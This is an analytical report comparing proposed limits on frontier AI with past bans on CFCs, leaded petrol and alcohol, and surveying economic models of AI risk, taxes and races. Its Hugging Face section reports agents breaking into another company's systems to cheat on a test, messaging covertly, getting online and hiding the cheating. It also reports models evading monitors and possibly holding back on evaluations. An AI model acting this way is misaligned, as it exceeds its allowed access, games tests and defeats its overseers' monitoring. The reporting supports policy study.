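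The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Sunstein draws on, puts more weight on enforcement. The Montreal Protocol, unlike Kyoto, included trade restrictions. Suppose a country saves $5 billion by staying out of a treaty, but loses $1 billion for every ten members because they refuse to trade the restricted goods with it. With 20 members, it loses $2 billion and still gains by staying out, but with 60 it loses $6 billion and is better off joining. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, describe how such restrictions can change a situation where every country is tempted to cheat into one where each wants to join as long as the others do.

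Trade restrictions alone probably would not have saved Kyoto. Members of the Montreal Protocol could stop buying CFCs and fridges from outsiders without much trouble, but making almost any traded product uses energy. Penalties broad enough to matter would have hurt the countries imposing them, many of which were only lukewarm about Kyoto to begin with.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

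Governments might not need trade penalties if the disaster were frightening enough. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and could keep whatever was left. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20 fund, which could cover this loss but couldn't be spent on chips. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

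In some groups, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6 and avoided the €15 loss. In others, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Half the groups also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Groups that suffered the disaster | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
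| Threshold and loss | 2 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 0 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss only | 10 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 10 of 10 | 80 |

Students cooperated well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought so few chips that they had no chance of avoiding the disaster. Those groups had proposed higher targets than the others, but most of their members then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

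Uncertainty about the threshold lowers what one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips, the tenth student's last chip determines whether he loses €15, so it is worth more than the €1 it costs. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to him, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. He would spend €1 to get 20 cents, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

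By the same arithmetic, a chip is worth less than €1 to the student who buys it if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four groups out of ten bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the disaster.

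Real governments might learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which 240 people, in groups of six, got $40 each and had ten rounds to contribute. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of these got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

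If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 90% of the groups that knew it would have escaped, compared with 30% of the groups that never got a warning. Of the groups warned that it was between $84 and $156, 40% would have escaped. A more precise warning, that it was between $108 and $132, raised the share to 70%. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance, although the groups with the more precise warning contributed significantly more money than those with none. Only two of the ten groups with the more precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their escape.

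People playing for small sums only roughly represent governments, which can bargain for years and punish one another. But the experiments are good evidence against relying on fear of an uncertain threshold to make separate parties hold back voluntarily. They don't show that a ban works better than a price. In the German game, a fine of €1 for every chip a student failed to buy would have made buying all 20 worthwhile. An enforced rule that everyone must buy 20 would also have worked.

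### Comparing the cases

Six well-known cases are far too few to separate one cause from another, and they aren't a fair sample. People write histories of the Montreal Protocol and of Prohibition, but rarely of bans that governments considered and dropped. Governments also tend to ban things that have become easy to give up, as the United States did with leaded petrol in 1996, which makes bans look more powerful than they are. The record is weakest on the question that matters most in theory, which is whether a strict limit is best near a known threshold for disaster. Governments didn't know of such a threshold in any of these cases, so none of them tests that argument.

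The availability of substitutes is the factor most consistently linked to whether a ban lasted. Bans on CFCs and leaded petrol lasted because customers could get nearly the same thing another way at a modest cost. DDT needed an exemption where the alternatives failed, and drinkers under Prohibition had no substitute they wanted. Having few producers helps but isn't essential, since hundreds of American refineries stopped using lead. The number of producers probably matters more when the banned product is hard to detect.

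Incentives were enough on their own where a government could tolerate some of the harmful activity. After 1933, American governments went back to taxing and licensing alcohol, and accepted that people would drink. To end the use of CFCs and leaded petrol, governments needed legal limits as well as incentives.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | DDT | Alcohol | New petrol cars in the EU | Greenhouse gases (Kyoto) |
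|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | None known in 1987 | None known | None known | None known | Possible for the climate, location unknown | Possible, location unknown |
| **Reversibility** | Ozone recovers over decades | Harm to children can be permanent | Residues last for years | Mixed | Warming lasts for centuries | Warming lasts for centuries |
| **Substitutes** | Good, once companies developed them | Good and cheap | Poor in some malaria areas | None that drinkers wanted | Good for most drivers, less profitable for many makers | Expensive or missing for many uses in 1997 |
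| **Producers** | About 15 | Hundreds of US refineries | Very few | Almost anyone | A few dozen | Almost everyone |
| **Measurability** | Good, even from the air | Good, but trading made checks harder | Good at factories, poor on farms | Poor | Good | Good at large plants, poorer elsewhere |
| **Value of the activity** | Small compared with the harm | Small compared with the harm | High against malaria, lower in farming | High to drinkers | High | Very high |
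| **Leakage** | Serious, but trade rules limited it | Minor | Possible, from malaria control to farms | Smuggling and home production | Minor, since the rule covers imported cars | Serious |
| **Outcome** | Ban held, with some cheating | Ban held | Ban with an exemption | Repealed | Weakening before it starts | US stayed out and world emissions rose |

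## How closely does dangerous AI development resemble a pollutant?

Frontier AI depends on even fewer suppliers than CFCs did, which should make it easier to control. Most of the other conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed are weaker or missing for AI.

### Developers and chip factories

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, compared with about 15 that made CFCs, and even fewer supply the hardware. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) explained that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes their key component, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC needs. Scher estimated that about three factories in the world produce the part of the chip that does the calculating, though he called this speculative. If he is right, inspectors at those factories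 could count every new AI chip.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the level at which Scher's treaty would start to apply, cost only $200,000 to $300,000 and would fit in an office. A data centre with 50,000 of them is difficult to hide, though, because it draws as much power as a town.

The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American limits on chip sales, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

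Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite having worse chips. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are only months behind. Closing a CFC factory left the world with fewer CFCs, but if an American AI developer closed, people could still copy the Chinese models at almost no cost, and Chinese developers could keep improving them.

### Substitutes and the money at stake

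People used CFCs to keep food cold and make stiff foam, and chemists found other ways to do both. The useful abilities of a very capable AI model are harder to separate from the dangerous ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help criminals exploit them. Scher makes the more general point that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

How much people would lose depends on what a government bans. If it banned only models more capable than today's, people could keep using existing ones, along with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A firm that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions would lose little, but a laboratory hoping that a far more capable model would find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease might have no substitute. Nobody can estimate how many such discoveries a ban would delay,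 whereas governments in 1987 could find out what people used CFCs for.

Scher contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value, which was $4 trillion when he spoke. This exaggerates the difference, because he is comparing one year's sales with what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits. Annual revenue is a fairer comparison. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. That is five times Scher's figure for all CFCs, or a little under twice as much after adjusting for inflation.

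Even that comparison is a poor measure of what a ban would cost, because OpenAI earns this money from models it could still sell if more capable ones were banned. Investment is a better guide to what companies expect from future AI. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, and much of the equipment could run existing models. But if a ban made only a tenth of the total worthless, the companies would lose $300 billion.

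The leading developers also have less reason than DuPont had to accept a ban. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI. If the law stopped them from building better models, their rivals could catch up and compete on price.

### Detecting a dangerous model

Scientists in Hawaii could detect illegal CFC-11 from factories in China without needing anyone's permission. A tonne of the gas also does about the same harm whoever releases it, so governments could add up the tonnes and limit the total.

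Regulators can detect an air pollutant by taking a sample, but to find a dangerous capability, evaluators have to give a model tasks and infer from the results what it could do elsewhere. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have designed the task badly, or the model may have held back.

One way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI reported in December 2026 that this method is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely to get past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

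Scientists got better at tracing CFCs over the years, but AI models may be getting harder to evaluate as they improve. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replied, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Another AI could be trained to translate, but Hobbhahn considered that a brittle solution.

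Governments can measure training compute much more easily, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. Suppose a dangerous model needs nine times as much compute as the law allows, and each year developers learn to get the same result with a third of the compute. After two years they could train that model legally. This is why Scher's treaty would restrict AI research as well as large training runs. He admits that checking whether researchers had obeyed would be one of the plan's weak points.

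### Mistakes that last

The ozone layer can recover despite a small amount of cheating, but a ban on an AI system that nobody could control would have to prevent cheating much more reliably.

Suppose 20 companies could each break a ban, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. If the ban covers a CFC and the companies are of similar size, cheating would produce an average of about 1% of the industry's former output each year. But if the ban covers an AI system that would escape human control for good, one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one within ten years is 87%.

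Some AI dangers are easier to recover from than others, even when a developer can't take back a model's weights. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, software companies can use it to find and repair flaws in their own products. Recovery is harder if the model helps someone make a dangerous biological virus, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

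A loss of control can also be temporary, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models, working as agents, could exploit flaws in software. The models guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems to try to cheat. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers described this as the first real case of AI escaping its developer's control.

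OpenAI had tried to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. But they found a way to leave messages in a service for downloading software, and used the same service to get online. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. They also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

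OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, after another alert. It then isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

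The harm was limited, and OpenAI could end the attack because it was running the model itself. OpenAI expects other models to have similar abilities soon, including ones that anyone can download, which no single company could switch off.

Many people, including OpenAI, called the incident a warning shot. The ozone hole was also a warning, but the Montreal Protocol, which came 28 months after scientists reported the hole, only halved CFCs. Governments agreed to end production later, after scientists had shown that CFCs were to blame.

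The Hugging Face incident got a quicker political response. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

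It isn't clear how much of this the incident caused. Three senators were also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, but people familiar with the talks said the main reason for them was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The agreement with China was also vague. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but that agreement doesn't limit what companies can build.

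The incident was also a less persuasive warning than the ozone hole. The hole came back every spring, and other scientists could measure it. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in because OpenAI chose to say so. Booth notes that the relevant laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

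People also disagree about what the incident showed. Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep, quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and ignored the warning signs. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that a test environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed off. If carelessness was the whole problem, better security would solve it and governments would not need to limit what models can do.

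Thomas and Khlaaf are right that OpenAI made the escape easier than it should have been. But poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. The incident is reasonable evidence that developers can't yet reliably control what their agents try to do. It is weaker evidence that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe, which a government would have to believe before banning such a system.

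### Montreal or Kyoto?

Scher uses the Montreal Protocol, along with treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to argue that a ban on superintelligence would not be unprecedented. He doesn't claim it would be easy, and points out that people expect far more from AI than they did from CFCs and that many don't yet see it as dangerous. His limited claim is sound, because governments banned CFCs, a profitable product made by private companies, before most of the predicted harm arrived, though they have never done this to a product that investors valued in trillions.

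Others give the precedent very little weight. When Tom Dlal praised the ozone treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter replied that ozone had been an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. That objection relies partly on hindsight, because the substitutes looked simple only after regulation had created a market for them.

Another commenter answered that AI development is concentrated too, with a few leading laboratories in one country, so pausing them for a while wouldn't be that hard. That may be true of a short pause, but a longer one would also have to cover the Chinese developers, who are only months behind.

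In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for a free-market think tank, the economist James Broughel compares the AI debate with the 1990s argument over the Kyoto Protocol. He asks whether AI that matches people across most tasks is possible, how dangerous it would be, and whether policy could prevent the danger at a reasonable cost. The possible answers produce eight scenarios, and in four of them he prefers what he calls resilience, letting markets make society richer and better able to cope with whatever goes wrong. In the other four, he thinks either resilience or prevention might be best, and he concludes that resilience should be the default.

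This conclusion follows from the choice of scenarios. In the four where resilience is the better strategy, such AI is impossible or harmless, or prevention can't work. Nobody would choose prevention in those cases, and their number doesn't show how likely they are. Broughel leaves the question open for the scenarios that matter, where the danger is real and governments can do something about it. He also accepts that strict rules make sense when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

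His warning about leakage is more convincing. A ban that careful companies obey could leave the most dangerous work to reckless ones, much as Kyoto limited emissions in richer countries while the world total kept rising. Countries could also stay out of Kyoto without losing much, and its successor, the Paris Agreement, has the same weakness. The United States left it on 27 January 2026, as Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*.

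Broughel adds, citing a blog post, that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the protocol. The target was 7% below the 1990 level, but according to the Environmental Protection Agency, American emissions in 2012 were about 5% above that level.

Few companies supply AI, as was true of CFCs, but people expect to gain a lot from it, as they do from fossil fuels. Whether the CFC treaty or a climate treaty is the better guide may depend on what governments come to believe about the danger. The United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Scher argues that countries have a similar reason not to build superintelligence, because a system that nobody controls would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would hold back even if its rivals didn't, although its restraint wouldn't protect it from what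 they built. A government that thought the risk was small, and that whoever built superintelligence first would dominate the world, would try to build it first.

American politicians are divided on what China would do. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from climate policy, recalls that many climate campaigners once saw China as an obstacle. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

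China's decision to join the Montreal Protocol is a better guide to whether it would accept limits on AI than its adoption of solar panels, because joining brought it funding and protected its trade. Solar panels are a poor guide because China makes money from selling them. American chip restrictions also put pressure on China, but they are meant to keep the United States ahead, and China can't end them by agreeing to limit its own AI.

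## What do economic models of AI risk recommend?

Even a government that knew exactly how dangerous an AI system was would have to decide how much danger to accept. Economists have modelled that decision, and other researchers have modelled how competing developers would respond to taxes, subsidies and penalties. The results of both kinds of model depend heavily on a few assumptions that are hard to check.

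### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people use it. The 1% is only an illustration. Another year of use makes everyone 10% richer, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises faster than their consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten times consumption.

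How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra money loses its value much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI carried a 2% annual risk instead of 1%, they should never use it in either case, because the ratio of benefit to risk would be only five.

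With γ at 2, well-being in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A person would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. In Jones's fuller model, this limit halves to about 7%, because people would also get richer without AI.

The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in the fuller model.

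| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 instead of 100 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. The high figures in the last row are still a poor guide to policy, because they depend on the assumptions that AI would double life expectancy and that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends his model to allow a pause, and its corrected results from August 2025 show that pausing is best under some assumptions.

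Jones's model also implies that people who accept the same estimate of the danger will still disagree about how much risk to take. People on low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to take bigger risks than the rich.

### Taxing a small chance of extinction

American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. That figure makes it possible to work out a Pigouvian tax on a model that might kill everyone. Suppose its release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people:

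1/10,000 × 8 billion × $10 million = $8 trillion

This is 160 times OpenAI's annual revenue. No developer could pay it, so the tax would act as a ban. The next table shows how the result changes with the probability, for a company that expects to earn $10 billion from the model.

| Chance of extinction | Correct tax | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | Drops the release |
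| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | Drops the release |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | Drops the release |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | Pays and releases |
| 1 in 10 billion | $8 million | Pays and releases |

The company decides against the release once the probability reaches 1 in 8 million. A regulator therefore doesn't need to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, because the tax would stop the release at either probability. The value assigned to a life also matters less than one might expect, because even at $1 million a life, the tax on a 1-in-10,000 risk would be $800 billion.

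But someone has to decide whether the model's risk is above or below 1 in 8 million. No test can measure a risk that small, and there are no past extinctions to count. The developer knows its model best, but it could save trillions of dollars by reporting a low figure, so the estimate has to come from the regulator or independent evaluators. They would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously. Whoever sets the probability effectively decides whether the company may release the model, as a licensing authority would.

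The tax also leaves out benefits that the developer can't collect. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so a model that would also prevent a million deaths from disease is worth releasing. But the people it saved would pay the company far less than $8 trillion, so a tax of that size would stop the release. The government could avoid this mistake by paying for the benefits as well as charging for the risk, but it would be simpler to compare the two itself and then allow or forbid the release.

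Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that the same value of life can justify enormous spending on safety. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person. In his main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output each year for a decade on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

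These results exclude the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. The weak point in Jones's estimate is how much safety the money would buy. In his main case, he assumes, without data, that spending a full year's output removes half of the risk that money can remove.

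### Adopting AI slowly

A society can also adopt a dangerous technology gradually and learn about it as it does so. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which AI spreads from one sector to another. In its main example, AI has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using AI could not then switch back, and each of these would suffer continuing damage of one to five times its output.

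The longer an economy goes without a disaster, the safer AI looks. If AI is dangerous in 20 of 100 such economies, about 13 of those 20 will have had their disaster within 20 years. AI is still dangerous in about seven of the remaining 87 or so, so the chance that AI is dangerous in an economy that has avoided disaster has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

In the model, the best policy is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as the risk falls. If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If AI raises growth to 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Surprisingly, the more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, because in the model a more capable AI also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also shifts more of the benefit into the distant future, so a few years' delay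 loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what AI produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt AI sooner.

Firms adopt AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector can correct this:

tax as a share of output = p × η × (δ − γ) ÷ (ρ − g)

Here p is the chance of a disaster this year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The total damage is δ and the part that firms bear is γ (not Jones's γ), both as multiples of output. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate of AI's productivity, adds up the damage over all future years.

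Suppose total damage would be four times the sector's output and firms would bear half of it. The chance of a disaster in the first year is 1%, η is 0.5 and ρ is 4%. If g is 2.6%, the tax is 1% × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 1.4%, or 71% of output. If g is 3.8%, the tax is 500%, which no firm could pay, so it amounts to a prohibition. Without a disaster, it would fall to about 210% after 20 years and about 82% after 40, gradually becoming an ordinary charge.

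Sector-specific taxes require the government to know a great deal about each sector. A single tax on all sectors is simpler, but it can't change the order in which they adopt AI. The firms that risk the least themselves still adopt it first, even if they could do the most damage to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. If a government can't tax each sector separately, banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen is better than leaving firms alone. Combining this temporary ban with a single tax on the other sectors works better still.

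The weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI. This assumption may make waiting look better than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues point to work by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn about AI's harms by using it. Faster adoption can then be the better policy, if it can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman also model the use of AI rather than its creation, but keeping AI out of schools or power stations wouldn't stop a system from escaping while its developer was testing it.

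### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that everyone agrees on the odds of a disaster, but real experts disagree, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about the threat from AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the award, call such fears overblown. When experts disagree like this, the regulator is unsure what the developer believes about the risk, whereas in Weitzman's formula she is unsure what clean-up will cost.

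Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion. The regulator expects the model to cause $15 billion of harm, but the developer expects $5 billion. If the developer has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to pay $5 billion, so it releases the model. It would not release the model if the regulator charged it $15 billion in advance.

Charging in advance works less well when the regulator wants a trial before deciding whether to approve a model. A trial reveals more about the risk but may harm people. A developer that is confident the model will pass expects a valuable product, so it wants a bigger trial than the risk justifies. A charge for each trial user would shrink the trial, but the right charge depends on how confident the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and developers would pretend to be less confident if it lowered the charge.

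A cap on the number of users avoids this problem. If the best trial has 10,000 users and every developer would like more, a cap of 10,000 produces a trial of that size whatever each developer believes. After seeing the trial results, the regulator allows the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best tax at this stage is either zero or the developer's entire revenue, which amounts to permitting or banning the release.

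Their case against taxes applies only to a charge that rises steadily with the number of users. They note that a tax taking all the revenue of any developer who departed from the best policy would work as well as the cap. In a 2025 model by Gans, taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome, but developers in that model have no private beliefs for the regulator to guess.

If a release can't be reversed, the regulator in this model skips the trial. She allows the release if she expects it to do more good than harm, and otherwise forbids it.

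The scheme is only as good as the regulator's judgement, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by her beliefs rather than the developer's. An overly fearful regulator would block useful products, and one under the industry's influence would approve dangerous ones. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers understand the risks much better than regulators do, and when courts can make developers pay.

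Their model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial carries a small risk. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test.

### Races between developers

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer, but rivals can push one another into taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. If the winner's precaution level is 0.5, there is a 50% chance of disaster.

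When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each ends up with the same level of precautions, and:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is negative, the chance of disaster is zero. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible skill. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e lowers these risks to zero and 60%.

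A binding safety rule would help the teams themselves. When two bitter rivals each take half the possible precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 50% chance of success. Each team therefore has a 25% chance of a good result. If a rule forced both to be completely safe, that chance would rise to 50%. Neither team would take full precautions alone, because it would probably lose.

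Openness increases the danger in this model. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a small lead could lose it by being careful. That would be a problem for rules requiring companies to disclose what their models can do. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later research in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in an intense race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

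*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies a race in which developers, rather than a government, impose penalties and rewards on one another. A safe developer can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

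If careless development is 50% faster, intervention is useful when the chance of disaster from carelessness is between 33% and 78%. Developers choose safety anyway when the risk is higher. When it is lower, carelessness is better for developers as a group, so punishing it only holds back innovation. Rewards for safe developers don't have this drawback. A punishment harsh enough to halt a careless rival makes safety the better strategy throughout the 33% to 78% range, although in the simplest version it also halts the developer who imposes it.

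These percentages seem strangely high because careless developers in the model lose their winnings in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. If the disaster also killed bystanders, intervention would be worthwhile at much lower risks. Han and colleagues' warning about excessive punishment therefore applies much more to ordinary product failures than to catastrophes.

Jensen and colleagues examine whether a government could make an AI race safer by changing the price of computing power. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between making AI more capable and making it safe, so a tax on computing power discourages safety work as well as capability work.

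Whether a chip tax improves safety depends on how much harder AI is to make safe as it becomes more capable, a quantity labeled θ. In the main example, four times as much computing power doubles what developers achieve in safety or capability work. Suppose the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, a 90% chance, and developers quadruple their computing power without changing how they divide it between the two. Doubling safety achievements doubles the odds, but doubling capability divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 2, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 82%, so a chip tax would improve safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93%, so the tax would make disaster more likely. If θ is exactly 1, the tax makes no difference.

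Nobody knows θ for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which suggests that θ is low. But training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers may be much easier than keeping control of a system more capable than its developers.

Subsidies can also backfire. Giving one developer slightly cheaper computing power may push its rival to cut corners on safety, even if the favoured developer is the more cautious of the two. A huge subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of assumptions but didn't prove them. The benefit of a huge subsidy depends on the leader wanting only to win. A leader that would profit from building a more powerful AI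 sooner might spend the subsidy on that instead.

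## Could taxes, permits and liability keep developers off dangerous paths?

Most proposals to tax AI are meant to replace lost income tax, protect electricity customers or cut carbon emissions, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Such a tax could still reduce catastrophic risk if it happened to discourage the activity that creates it. Some liability proposals are meant specifically to prevent catastrophes.

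### Taxes on profits, tokens and training

Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes could discourage harm, distribute the gains and fund oversight. Of these, funding oversight may help safety most. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, up to $10 million, which OpenAI takes in in less than two hours. A tax may also be easier to pass than other AI laws, because the Senate can approve tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

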